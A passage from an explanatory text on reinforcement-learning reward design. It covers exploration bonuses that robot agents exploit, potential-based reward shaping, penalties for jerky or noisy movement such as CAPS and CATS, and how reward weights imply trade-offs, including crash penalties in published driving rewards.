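Changing the weights had far less effect. With no limit on shadow, the clear part of the image was about 59% when the shadow term had no weight, and about 61% when it had a weight of 1 and the closeness term had none. Counting only clear images towards coverage had a much larger effect than rewarding clear images separately. Surprisingly, the moderate limit also gave the highest success rates on small and large targets. Bi and colleagues think that agents trained without a limit did not learn how ribs block the view. The test used only four tumours and two rib cages, all in simulation, so differences of a few points in success rate are weak evidence.

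### When repeated coverage earns a reward

The swaying agent that earned 19.9 by making the same floor tile reappear was invented, but similar failures occur in practice. *Learning to Visually Navigate in Photorealistic Environments Without any Supervision* (2020) first used a bonus that varied continuously with how new the agent's surroundings were. The reward rose during training, but the agent exploited the bonus for trivial gains and covered little ground. The researchers replaced it with a fixed reward for each new grid cell. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a football example in which an agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it and let go repeatedly.

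Rewarding only the first visit also has a drawback. *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration* (2020) describes an agent that starts in the middle of a large building and explores one half. To reach the other half, it must cross familiar ground, where it gets no reward. The paper therefore keeps rewarding the agent for seeing familiar places, with an amount that depends on how often it has seen them.

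Ye and colleagues use a similar compromise. They divide the building into blocks 2.5 metres wide and give the agent

$$r_{\text{explore}} = 0.25 \times \frac{0.995^{\,t}}{v}$$

where $v$ is the number of steps it has spent in its current block and $t$ is the time since the episode began. Leaving aside the decay over time, ten steps in one block earn 0.73, while one step in each of ten new blocks earns 2.5. The agent can still earn something by staying put, but it does much better by moving on.

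Some tasks require a robot to visit the same places repeatedly. In *Deep R-Learning for Continual Area Sweeping*, Shah, Jiang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that patrols an area where events of interest happen more often in some places than in others. A reward for covering new ground would stop after the first round, so they train the robot to maximise the rate at which it detects events.

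The choice of coverage term can also affect how human the agent's behaviour looks. Ye and colleagues noticed that their agents did not stop and turn to look around a room, as a person might, and attributed this to rewarding them for visiting places rather than seeing them.

### An agent that delays success

Suppose the designer of the room search gives the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the keys, which ends the episode, and 0.5 for each floor cell it covers for the first time. The agent has seen the keys and can reach them on its next step. It could instead cover some of the remaining cells first, one per step, and still be one step from the keys afterwards.

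If it takes the keys at once, its return from that point is 10. If it covers $n$ cells first, its return is

$$G_n = 0.5\,(1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}) + 10\gamma^n = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}\,(1-\gamma^n) + 10\gamma^n$$

Subtracting 10 gives the gain from waiting:

$$G_n - 10 = (1-\gamma^n)\left(\frac{0.5}{1-\gamma} - 10\right)$$

The first bracket is always positive, so whether waiting raises the return depends on the second. Waiting raises it when $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds 10, that is, when $\gamma$ is above 0.95. The number of uncovered cells affects the size of the gain or loss but not its direction. The figures below are for ten uncovered cells.

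| Discount factor | Return from the ten cells | Value of the later bonus | Total if the agent waits | Total if it takes the keys |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 3.26 | 3.49 | 6.74 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.99 | 10.00 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4.78 | 9.04 | 13.82 | 10 |

With the discount factor of 0.99 used for the room search so far, the best policy is to find the keys, leave them and cover the rest of the floor before coming back for them. The agent would gain slightly by waiting even if it had to walk back 54 steps from the last cell without earning anything. This would look absurd to a person watching. Raising the bonus above 50 would fix this, but the designer would have to repeat the calculation after every change to the discount factor or cell size.

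Ye and colleagues saw this behaviour in their own agents, which received 2.5 for success along with the exploration reward. The agents tended to wander around the target for some time before stopping, and some walked up to it and then past it. These failures generally occurred when the agent spotted its target early in the episode, while the exploration reward was highest.

To fix this, the team trained a second policy on the success reward alone and let it take over for the last fifth of training. The agents became more efficient, and a score that gives full credit only for reaching the target by the shortest path rose from 7.6% to 9.8%. But the success rate fell from 30.8% to 26.6%, because without the exploration reward the agents explored less and often gave up too early.

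Any reward that an agent can keep collecting until it succeeds may have the same effect. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a bicycle agent that earns an extra reward for staying balanced. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, its best policy may be to ride in circles forever.

### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to give an agent guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a *potential function* $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state according to how promising it seems. On each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives, in addition to its ordinary reward,

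$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is *potential-based reward shaping*. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses when it moves back.

To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the shaping rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, discounting them like any other reward:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big]$$

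The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels with $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive:

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, the total added reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the policies keep their order. The cancellation happens on every run, so it also holds on average when outcomes are random. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

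This removes the delay in the room search. Let $\Phi$ be 0.5 times the number of cells covered so far, and zero once the agent has the keys. Suppose the agent has covered 40 cells, so that $\Phi = 20$, and the discount factor is 0.99. Taking the keys at once now gives 10 − 20 = −10, while covering ten more cells first gives 9.04 − 20 = −10.96. Taking the keys at once is better by 0.96, exactly as it would be with the success bonus alone.

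The potential must be reset to zero at the end of the episode. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on the state in which the agent finishes, which the agent can influence. If the designer forgot the reset in the room search, taking the keys at once would give 9.80 and waiting would give 11.43, so the agent would again do better by waiting. The ordinary coverage reward has the same flaw, because it is also a difference between two successive states and the agent keeps what it has gained when the episode ends. According to Müller and Kudenko, the reset must also apply when a time limit cuts the episode off.

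### What shaping can and cannot change

The guarantee holds even for a bad potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to let a vision language model supply the potential, since the model's mistakes cannot change how the policies rank. But a bad potential can still waste a lot of training. According to a University of Queensland textbook, shaping may slow an agent's learning as well as speed it up.

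In theory, the ideal potential for each state is the best return the agent could obtain from it. Müller and Kudenko explain that with this potential, every best action earns a reward of exactly zero and every other action earns a negative reward. They tested this on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates of future return were all zero, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it failed to learn a stable route within 100,000 steps, despite having perfect guidance.

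Their analysis also shows a problem with the potential of 0.5 per cell. The step on which the agent takes the keys earns 10 − 20 = −10. Taking them is still the best choice, because delaying leads to a lower total reward, but early in training the agent sees only a large penalty for reaching its goal. With initial estimates of zero, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require the potential to stay between zero and the success bonus. At 0.05 per cell, the potential in a room of 100 cells would never exceed 5, so taking the keys would always earn a positive reward. They also show that the incentive to finish at the goal has to come from the original reward, so shaping cannot replace the success bonus.

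Designers should therefore use potential-based shaping for things that matter only as a means to the goal. In the room search, covered floor has no value once the agent has the keys, so coverage belongs in the potential. For a cleaning robot, covering the floor is the job, so coverage should count in full. Closeness also matters for its own sake in Bi and colleagues' ultrasound system, since a nearer probe gives a better image. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes a direct reward as depending on the current value of $\Phi$, and a potential-based reward as depending on its improvement. Rewriting closeness as a potential might help the agent learn, but closeness would no longer affect which scanning path was best.

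The same holds for anything a designer adds to make an agent look more human. Suppose the designer tries to stop the camera twitching by adding a potential of 1 when the camera points ahead and 0 when it points aside. At a discount factor of 0.99, swinging the camera aside gives a reward of −1, and swinging it back on the next step gives 0.99. Discounted to the start, the two rewards total −0.0199. Keeping the camera straight gives −0.01 on each step, which also totals −0.0199. The reward for swinging back offsets the penalty for swinging aside, so the potential penalises twitching no more than holding still. If the twitching policy finds the keys one step sooner, it remains better by the same margin as without the potential.

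Shaping may still affect the behaviour a designer sees, because training often stops before it reaches the best policy. Where several policies tie, shaping can also influence which one the agent learns. Neither effect is dependable. *EvIL* (2024) states that, in theory, this kind of shaping changes how fast the agent reaches the best policy but not the value of that policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that this guarantee holds in modern training systems only under certain conditions.

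A behaviour term has to change the objective. A penalty of 0.05 for each camera reversal does this, because the agent cannot recover the lost reward by turning the camera again.

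## Penalising jerky and noisy movement

Counting reversals works for a camera that turns left or right. A robot arm or a walking robot has many motors that take continuous commands, so its designers need a more general measure of abruptness. They also need to know why the movement is abrupt, because some causes lie outside the reward.

### Why trained policies jitter

Jerky movement, like the twitching searcher's camera swings, goes unpenalised when the reward has no term for it. Simulation can make this worse. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) describes simulated motors that can change their torque (turning force) instantly and without limit. Policies come to rely on abrupt changes that a real motor cannot make.

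Extreme actions can also be the best ones when only speed counts, since the quickest way to move a weight to a target is often to push as hard as possible and then brake as hard as possible. But training sometimes settles on extremes even where they are wrong. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) built a toy task in which the ideal action equalled the remaining distance to the goal. Their agents learned something close to an on-off switch, pushing hard one way and then the other. The researchers suspected that agents picked up this habit early and could not unlearn it.

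Exploration also adds noise. PPO and SAC, two common training algorithms, learn policies that choose actions partly at random, which makes movement noisy if the engineer keeps the randomness after training. Using the policy's average action removes this randomness but often leaves a lot of jitter. Mysore and colleagues even found that PPO and SAC tended to learn smoother policies than algorithms without built-in randomness.

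Finally, the network may respond to a tiny change in what it observes with a large change in action. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, trace this to the *critic*, a second network that estimates the return each action will lead to. Training moves the policy towards the actions that the critic rates highest. If the ratings are nearly flat, a small change in the state can move the highest point a long way. Lee and colleagues express this as a bound on the policy's sensitivity $L$:

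$$L \le \frac{M}{\mu}$$

$M$ measures how fast the critic's preferred direction of change shifts with the state, and $\mu$ measures how sharply its ratings peak at the best action. On a pendulum task, the preferred direction reversed between consecutive steps 25% of the time. Training the critic to be smoother and keep a clear peak cut this to 2%. The bound is only a guide, because in five of the six tasks ordinary critics had such a peak in fewer than half of the states visited.

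### Jitter over time and sensitivity to noise

A policy can look smooth in simulation and still shake on a real robot. Suppose the policy sets a motor's force to eight times the robot's observed tilt. With perfect sensing, a 0.1-degree change in tilt between steps changes the force by 0.8 units. If the real sensor's error varies by 2 degrees between readings, the force jumps by about 16 units.

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects in one equation:

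$$\frac{da}{dt} = J\,\frac{ds}{dt} + J\,\frac{d\epsilon}{dt}$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s$ the true state, $\epsilon$ the sensor error and $J$ how much the action changes for a small change in the observation. The term with $s$ produces *jitter over time*, which is visible even in a noise-free simulator. The term with $\epsilon$ reflects *sensitivity to noise*. The robot's motion changes the state only in certain directions, whereas sensor error can point in any direction, so a policy may be steady along its usual path but unstable when the observation is slightly off that path.

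### What each penalty measures

The most common penalty charges for the change in action between steps:

$$P_1 = \|a_t - a_{t-1}\|^2$$

The bars give the length of a vector, so for a robot with several motors this adds up the squared changes. A stricter version charges for the change of that change:

$$P_2 = \|a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}\|^2$$

Energy penalties charge for effort, either through the squared torque or through mechanical power, which is torque multiplied by the speed of the joint:

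$$P_\tau = \sum_j \tau_j^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad P_{\text{power}} = \sum_j |\tau_j\,\omega_j|$$

A motor pushing against a wall produces torque but does not turn, so only the torque version of the penalty applies. If the simulator does not provide torque values, designers can use the squared size of the action, $\|a_t\|^2$, as a rough substitute.

If the twitching camera's 20-degree swing counts as 1, its actions alternate between +1 and −1. Each step changes the action by 2, so the penalty is 4 under $P_1$. These changes alternate between +2 and −2, a difference of 4, so the penalty is 16 under $P_2$. An action that rises steadily by 0.1 per step has a penalty of 0.01 under $P_1$ and zero under $P_2$.

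| Sequence of actions | $P_1$ per step | $P_2$ per step | Squared action per step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alternating between +1 and −1 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Rising by 0.1 each step | 0.01 | 0 | Grows with the action |
| Held at +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swaying between +1 and −1 every 100 steps | 0.002 | 0.000008 | 0.5 |

$P_1$ penalises a steady ramp even when the task needs one. Because it squares each change in the action, it also penalises a sudden change much more than a gradual one of the same total size. A single jump from 0 to 1 gives a penalty of 1, but ten steps of 0.1 give a total of 0.1. Without the square, both would give 1. $P_2$ penalises a steady ramp only when it starts or stops.

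Neither penalty catches a camera that turns 20 degrees in the same direction on every step, so aimless spinning goes unpenalised. Penalising the squared action does catch it, but penalises a useful look round the room just as much and does not distinguish steady turning from a twitch. All the penalties on change also miss slow swaying. *Athena-WBC* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a simulated 80-kilogram humanoid trained to copy recorded human movements. Some movements kept a slow sway, and raising the weight on changes between steps did not remove it.

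Whether these terms penalise jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, depends on what the action sets, although engineers often call them jerk penalties. If the action sets a force, $P_1$ roughly measures jerk. If it sets a target position, $P_2$ is closer to a penalty on acceleration, so the designer has to compute jerk from the recorded movement. The policy also needs to observe its own recent actions, because otherwise two situations with identical observations can carry different penalties.

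### In the reward or in the training loss

A designer can subtract the penalty from the reward:

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} - w\,\|a_t - a_{t-1}\|^2$$

The agent will then accept jerky movement whenever the reward it gains exceeds the penalty. In the room search, twitching can save one step, which adds about 0.055 to the return. With the penalty weight $w$ at 0.0002, the penalty for 60 steps of twitching is about 0.035, so the agent should keep twitching. With $w$ at 0.001, the penalty is about 0.18 and the steady policy has the higher return, ignoring the small penalty for its few turns.

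The alternative is a *regulariser*, an extra term in the *training loss*, which is the quantity that the algorithm lowers by adjusting the network's weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\|\mu(s_t) - \mu(s_{t+1})\|^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the algorithm's usual loss and $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action in state $s$. Mysore and colleagues argue that it is better to encourage smoothness through the loss than through the reward. A reward penalty affects the policy only through an estimate of future return, and that estimate may be inaccurate, whereas the regulariser compares the network's outputs and adjusts the weights directly.

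Smoothing still has to be traded off against the task, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A reward penalty has the advantage that it can teach the agent to choose a route on which it will not need abrupt actions later. Without a smoothness term in the reward, the return no longer reflects smoothness, so the designer has to measure it separately.

### CAPS and Lipschitz limits

Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), which Mysore and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds two regularisers. One targets jitter over time by keeping actions on consecutive steps similar. The other targets sensitivity to noise by keeping the actions for a state and a randomly perturbed version of it similar.

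To compare policies, the team split the sequence of actions into frequencies, as one might split a sound into notes:

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

$M_i$ is the strength of frequency $f_i$, $n$ is the number of frequencies, and $f_s$ is the rate at which actions are recorded. Rapid shaking raises the score, so a lower score means smoother movement, but scores from different tasks cannot be compared.

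CAPS improved the smoothness score in all 16 combinations of four algorithms and four simulated tasks, but its effect on return varied. On the pendulum with TD3, the smoothness score fell by 87% (lower is smoother), but the return also fell, from −153 to −173, because the agent reached its goal more slowly. On a four-legged walker with PPO, the return rose from 3,735 to 4,257. On a real drone, CAPS cut power use by almost 80% compared with an earlier controller that relied on elaborate smoothness rewards.

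*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later simplified CAPS by dropping the comparison with noisy states, which it notes had mattered less than the comparison over time. Its method, Grad-CAPS, penalises changes in the rate at which actions change, so actions can still change quickly if they do so steadily.

Another line of work limits the policy's sensitivity everywhere. A function is *Lipschitz continuous* if some constant $K$ caps how much its output can change relative to its input. The policy that multiplied tilt by eight has a $K$ of 8. Lipschitz-constrained policies, a method for humanoid robots that *DAMP* (2026) still uses, add this regulariser:

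$$\mathcal{L}_{GP} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_s \log \pi(a \mid s)\|^2\right]$$

It penalises the rate at which the probability of an action changes with the state. If the policy adds random noise of a fixed size $\sigma$ to its average action, the penalty is $\|J\|^2/\sigma^2$, where $\|J\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$. It therefore discourages a strong response to any small change in observation, even one the robot's own motion would never produce.

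This approach has several weaknesses. Computing the gradients takes a lot of graphics memory, so *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* replaces them with a limit on the network's weights, which uses less memory. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, object to using one limit for all directions, since a robot may need to yield in one direction and stay stiff in another. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found that the method caused jitter on a double pendulum with one algorithm. They blame its focus on changes in observation that are much smaller than real sensor noise.

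### What the methods of 2026 achieve

Two humanoid studies from 2026 differ on where to apply the penalty. Jiang and colleagues compared four versions of their humanoid on movements not used in training. A version succeeded if it stayed close to the recorded movement throughout.

| Smoothing | Success, ordinary movements | Success, harder movements | Action change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Penalties in the reward | 98.2% | 91.8% | 0.54 |
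| None | 99.5% | 95.3% | 1.46 |
| CAPS regulariser | 98.8% | 93.3% | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAPS regulariser | 99.0% | 93.4% | 0.56 |

Grad-CAPS produced movement almost as smooth as the reward penalties did, and it succeeded more often. But only the version with reward penalties also penalised effort, so the placement of the smoothness penalty may not explain the whole difference.

Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, got the opposite result on a smaller humanoid. With reward penalties on both the change in action and the rate at which that change varied, the robot earned a task return of 36.0 for following speed commands, against 30.7 for a Lipschitz-constrained policy. Its legs also moved more smoothly, with an action change of 5.9 against 8.8. Penalising only the change in action gave a higher return of 39.0, but movement was much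 rougher, with an action change of 12.0. The choice of penalty terms and weights can evidently matter more than whether they are part of the reward or the loss.

Panchal and colleagues replace the penalties with limits, set separately for arms and legs because legs have to react to the ground. Once a joint passes 70% of its limit, training treats the episode as increasingly likely to end, which would mean losing future rewards. On the real robot, this method cut the arms' action change from 0.25 to 0.10 and left the legs' almost the same.

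Other new methods redefine which actions should be similar. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) train the network to predict its next action from the previous state, then pull the actual action towards the prediction. They also penalise changes in how quickly the action changes. Lee and colleagues smooth the critic instead of the policy. The table gives results on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, before and after smoothing.

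| Method | Algorithm | Return | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kwak and Hwang | SAC | 4,476 → 4,665 | 0.82 → 0.58 |
| Lee and colleagues | TD3 | 4,834 → 5,563 | 1.99 → 1.27 |
| Ahn and colleagues | SAC | 4,189 → 4,714 | 1.27 → 0.42 |

Walker gives too favourable a picture of these methods. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, Kwak and Hwang's method with PPO cut the smoothness score by 90%, but the return fell from 2,902 to 2,691. All three studies also come from the same group at Kyung Hee University.

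Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested their regulariser on a real four-legged robot. The regulariser compares each state with random points nearby, at distances set by the robot's last movement, and concentrates on the worst cases. The robot walked more smoothly, used less energy and followed speed commands about as accurately as before. When the commands changed very suddenly, the robot fell over under the ordinary policy but kept walking under the smoothed one.

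### CATS: one penalty, raised gradually

CATS, Ahn and colleagues' October 2026 method, keeps only the simplest part of CAPS, the penalty on differences between consecutive actions. Researchers had generally assumed that this penalty could not protect against sensor noise because it compares only consecutive states.

Suppose two different states, $u$ and $v$, can both lead to the same next state $s'$. The penalty pulls the action in $u$ towards the action in $s'$, and does the same for $v$. So the actions in $u$ and $v$ also move towards each other, although the formula never compares them. To make this precise, let $L_T$ be the average squared difference between an action and the next one, and $L_S$ the average squared difference between actions in two states drawn at random from those that lead to the same $s'$. For a given $s'$,

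$$\mathbb{E}\|\mu(u)-\mu(s')\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\mu(u)-\mu(v)\|^2 + \|\bar\mu-\mu(s')\|^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average action over the states that lead to $s'$. The last term cannot be negative. Averaging over all next states therefore gives

$$L_S \le 2L_T$$

For example, suppose two states are equally likely to have led to $s'$, with actions of 0.2 and 0.6, and the action in $s'$ is 0.5. Then $L_T$ is the average of 0.09 and 0.01, which is 0.05. Two random draws give different states half the time, so $L_S$ is half of 0.16, or 0.08, which is within the limit of 0.10.

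The proof covers states that share a next state, whereas sensor noise confuses states that are close together. Ahn and colleagues assume that nearby states often lead to the same next states, and their measurements mostly support this. When they added noise to the observations, CATS policies reacted about as little as policies trained with several methods designed to resist noise, except on one lunar-landing task with SAC. On Hopper with SAC, under the heaviest noise they tried, CATS scored 1,846 and the unsmoothed policy scored 1,114.

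The strength of the penalty rises in a straight line from zero to its full value over training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \frac{k}{K}\,\lambda L_T$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps taken so far and $K$ is the total planned. A strong penalty at the start keeps actions alike before the agent has learned which ones earn reward. A penalty that grows later smooths behaviour that already works. The team compared this schedule with constant penalties, including one at half strength, which has the same average over training. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot.

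| Penalty | Ant with SAC: return | Smoothness score | Walker with PPO: return | Smoothness score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3,656 | 2.29 | 3,510 | 1.68 |
| Half strength throughout | 3,129 | 0.53 | 3,777 | 0.46 |
| Full strength throughout | 2,572 | 0.29 | 3,188 | 0.34 |
| Rising to full strength | 4,251 | 0.56 | 4,071 | 0.41 |

The rising penalty gave the highest return in five of six such comparisons. Its advantage over both constant penalties is clear on Ant with SAC, but on Walker the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gain may be partly due to chance.

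Across five tasks and two algorithms, CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63% on average. On Ant, Hopper and Walker, it was the only method tested that never reduced the average return. It increased training time by about 20% and added one setting to tune. The comparison somewhat favours CATS, because the researchers tuned it for these experiments but took the settings for most of the other methods from Kwak and Hwang's earlier study. A separate test avoids much of this problem by comparing methods at matched levels of smoothness. In that test, penalising differences over time preserved much more return under strong smoothing than penalising differences between nearby states.

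On a real robot arm, the unsmoothed policy brought the hand within 10 centimetres of its target and held it there in 8% of 36 attempts, compared with 50% for CAPS and 72% for CATS. In simulation, all three had succeeded in every attempt. When the limit was tightened to 5 centimetres, CATS succeeded in only 17% of attempts on the real arm, so removing the shaking only partly solved the problem.

### When smoothing spoils learning

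A penalty in the reward can teach an agent to do nothing. At the start of training, the key-searching agent finds the keys in about one episode in 1,000, so the bonus of 10 adds less than 0.01 to its average return. If it turns its camera left or right at random, it reverses on about half of its steps. At 0.05 per reversal, the penalties total roughly 2.5 over a 500-step episode, after discounting. The agent can avoid them by keeping the camera still. Finding the keys would give a higher return, but the agent may stop looking around before it learns this. A regulariser can fail in a similar way, because a network that gives the same action in every state satisfies it perfectly.

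The published failures are less extreme than freezing. Jiang and colleagues' humanoid, trained with reward penalties, failed at some fast movements that its body could perform. Training on the failed movements alone did not fix all of them. With the smoothness and effort penalties removed, success on fast training movements rose from 96.4% to 98.8%. When Kwak and Hwang tested smoothing on a robot arm that lifts a cube, the average return barely changed, but its spread across training runs doubled. They think the smoothing restricted exploration so much that some runs never learned the task properly.

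Starting a penalty too early in the range of movement can also backfire. When Panchal and colleagues started their penalty at 50% of each limit instead of 70%, training collapsed, with the task return falling from 35.0 to 27.5 and the robot exceeding its limits more often. Some loss of performance is unavoidable when the goal is speed. Kobayashi and Yamanaka's smoothing slowed their simulated Ant, whose task is to run as fast as possible.

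Before increasing a smoothness penalty, the designer should check the success rate on the fastest movements the task requires, because an average over mostly easy cases can hide failures on these movements.

### Smooth is not the same as human-like

Movement can be very smooth without looking human, as a welding robot's is. A heavy penalty on changes in movement would also discourage the pauses and backtracking of a person searching for something. Even a simple human reach has features besides smoothness. The hand follows a fairly straight path and usually speeds up once and slows down once.

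In 2020, Flageat, Arulkumaran and Bharath, in *Incorporating Human Priors into Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, turned findings about human movement into costs for a simulated robot arm at Imperial College London. The arm had three joints and reached for targets on a flat surface. The reward paid for progress towards the target and subtracted a weighted cost for one of the following:

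- *Duration:* the time elapsed, as a share of the time allowed.
- *Energy:* the size of the command to the motors, $\|a_t\|$.
- *Directness:* the distance between the hand and the straight line from start to target.
- *Smoothness:* the change in the hand's velocity, $\|v_t - v_{t-1}\|$.
- *Continuity:* the change in the speed of each joint, added over the joints.

To make the costs comparable, the team divided each quantity by a maximum, squared the result and capped it at 1. They trained a separate agent with each cost and compared the movements with human values from earlier studies. Path length is measured relative to a straight line, and a speed peak is a moment when the hand switches from speeding up to slowing down.

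| Cost in the reward | Jerk | Path length | Speed peaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 16.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Duration | 0.06 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Energy | 0.04 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Directness | 0.02 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Smoothness | 0.05 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Continuity | 0.02 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| *People* | *0.018* | *1.2* | *1.25* |

Two of the agents had almost the same level of jerk as people, but their hands travelled about three times the direct distance, compared with 1.2 times for people. A designer who measured only jerk would have wrongly concluded that the arm moved like a human one. The costs also affected the qualities that other costs were meant to improve. The directness cost reduced jerk more than the smoothness cost did, probably because an arm that stays near a straight line has fewer corrections to make.

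The human figures come from other experiments, and Flageat and colleagues did not report asking anyone whether the robot's movements looked human. The table also covers only one cost at a time, so it doesn't show whether combining costs would have shortened the path.

For the room search, the designer could add limits on path length relative to the shortest route and on the number of pauses in each room. Pushing the agent beyond the officers' range, towards a search with no pauses, would make its movement smoother but less like theirs.

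## Setting the weights between performance and behaviour

The weights in an agent's reward function determine how much task success it will give up for better behaviour, such as smoother movement. Doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

### Reading a weight as a price

Suppose the key-searching agent works in a larger building, where a jittery camera raises its success rate from 96% to 97%. With a bonus of 10, the extra percentage point earns 0.1 per episode on average. Suppose also that the jitter consists of 100 full reversals per search. The squared penalty on changes in action charges 4λ for each one, where λ is the penalty's weight. Leaving discounting aside, the jitter pays for itself unless

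$$100 \times 4\lambda > 0.01 \times 10, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \lambda > 0.00025$$

The designer can also start from a weight and work out the trade-off it implies. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty for the 100 reversals is 0.4, so the agent will give up as much as four percentage points of success to avoid them. If the designer would not accept a fall in success from 97% to 93% in return for a steady camera, the weight is too high, even if the rollouts look good.

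Changing another reward term changes the break-even weight. If the designer raises the bonus from 10 to 50 to stop the agent from delaying success, the break-even weight rises to 0.00125. A penalty weight that used to stop the jitter may then be too low.

The trade-off also applies to each reversal separately. If ten of the 100 reversals produce the whole gain in success, the agent earns the most reward by dropping the other 90 at any positive weight λ and keeping the useful ten until λ exceeds 0.0025. A moderate penalty can therefore remove wasted movement while leaving useful movement.

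### What published driving rewards charge for a crash

The audit of driving rewards by Knox and colleagues shows how strange the trade-offs between performance and behaviour can become when nobody works them out. In the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the agent received a reward of 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. Moving the whole car onto the pavement or into the opposite lane reduced the reward by 2. New crash damage, which Knox and colleagues give on a scale from 0 to 1, had a weight of only 0.00002. Wrecking the car completely therefore reduced the reward by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress, while driving fully onto the pavement reduced it by as much as losing two metres.

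A crash also ends the drive, so the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. This gives a competent driver a reason to avoid crashing, but an incompetent one can still earn more by driving than by staying parked. Knox and colleagues calculate that a car earns about 501 if it crashes after 500 metres and 0 if it stays parked.

Weights are especially easy to misjudge when one term applies at every step and another applies once. A highway-driving reward in the audit subtracts 10 for a collision and adds up to 1 per step for speed. If the simulator runs at 30 steps a second, as Knox and colleagues assume, a car at top speed makes up the collision penalty in a third of a second, even though the penalty is ten times the largest speed reward for a single step.

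As the first section reported, seven of the nine rewards preferred a drive that ends in a crash to a car that never sets off. Knox and colleagues put the other two through a harder check by asking how often the car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. They looked for the success rate $p$ at which driving and parking earn the same on average:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

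One of the two rewards was for crossing an intersection. A successful crossing earned 0.8, waiting until time ran out earned −1, and a crash halfway earned −10.1. Trying to cross therefore scores the same on average as waiting when the probability of success, $p$, is about 0.835, or five successful crossings for every crash. Since a crossing is only about 20 metres long, this is a crash every 110 metres. The other, stricter reward breaks even at about one crash per kilometre, which is roughly 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where road-safety standards do not apply, but none of the others came close to an acceptable level of risk.

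Other checks in the audit help explain how such weightings survive. All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the agent drove satisfactorily. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely gave the full reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Without those details, a reader cannot work out how much a crash reduces the agent's total reward. Knox and colleagues also warn against terms that overlap. A reward with separate penalties for collisions and repair bills penalises the same damage twice, so the total penalty is larger than either weight suggests.

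A practical argument for low crash penalties is that an agent crashes often early in training, and a heavy penalty may teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves, much as CATS raises its smoothness penalty. The final weight should still reflect the risk that people would accept on the road.

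They suggest finding that weight by expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a manoeuvre that raises the risk of one death by one in a million would cost $11.60. Comfort and politeness have no official price, but a designer can ask people how much they would pay for each. In the room search, the designer could ask the officers how many extra failed searches in 100 they would accept for a steady camera.

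### Tuning weights by trial and error

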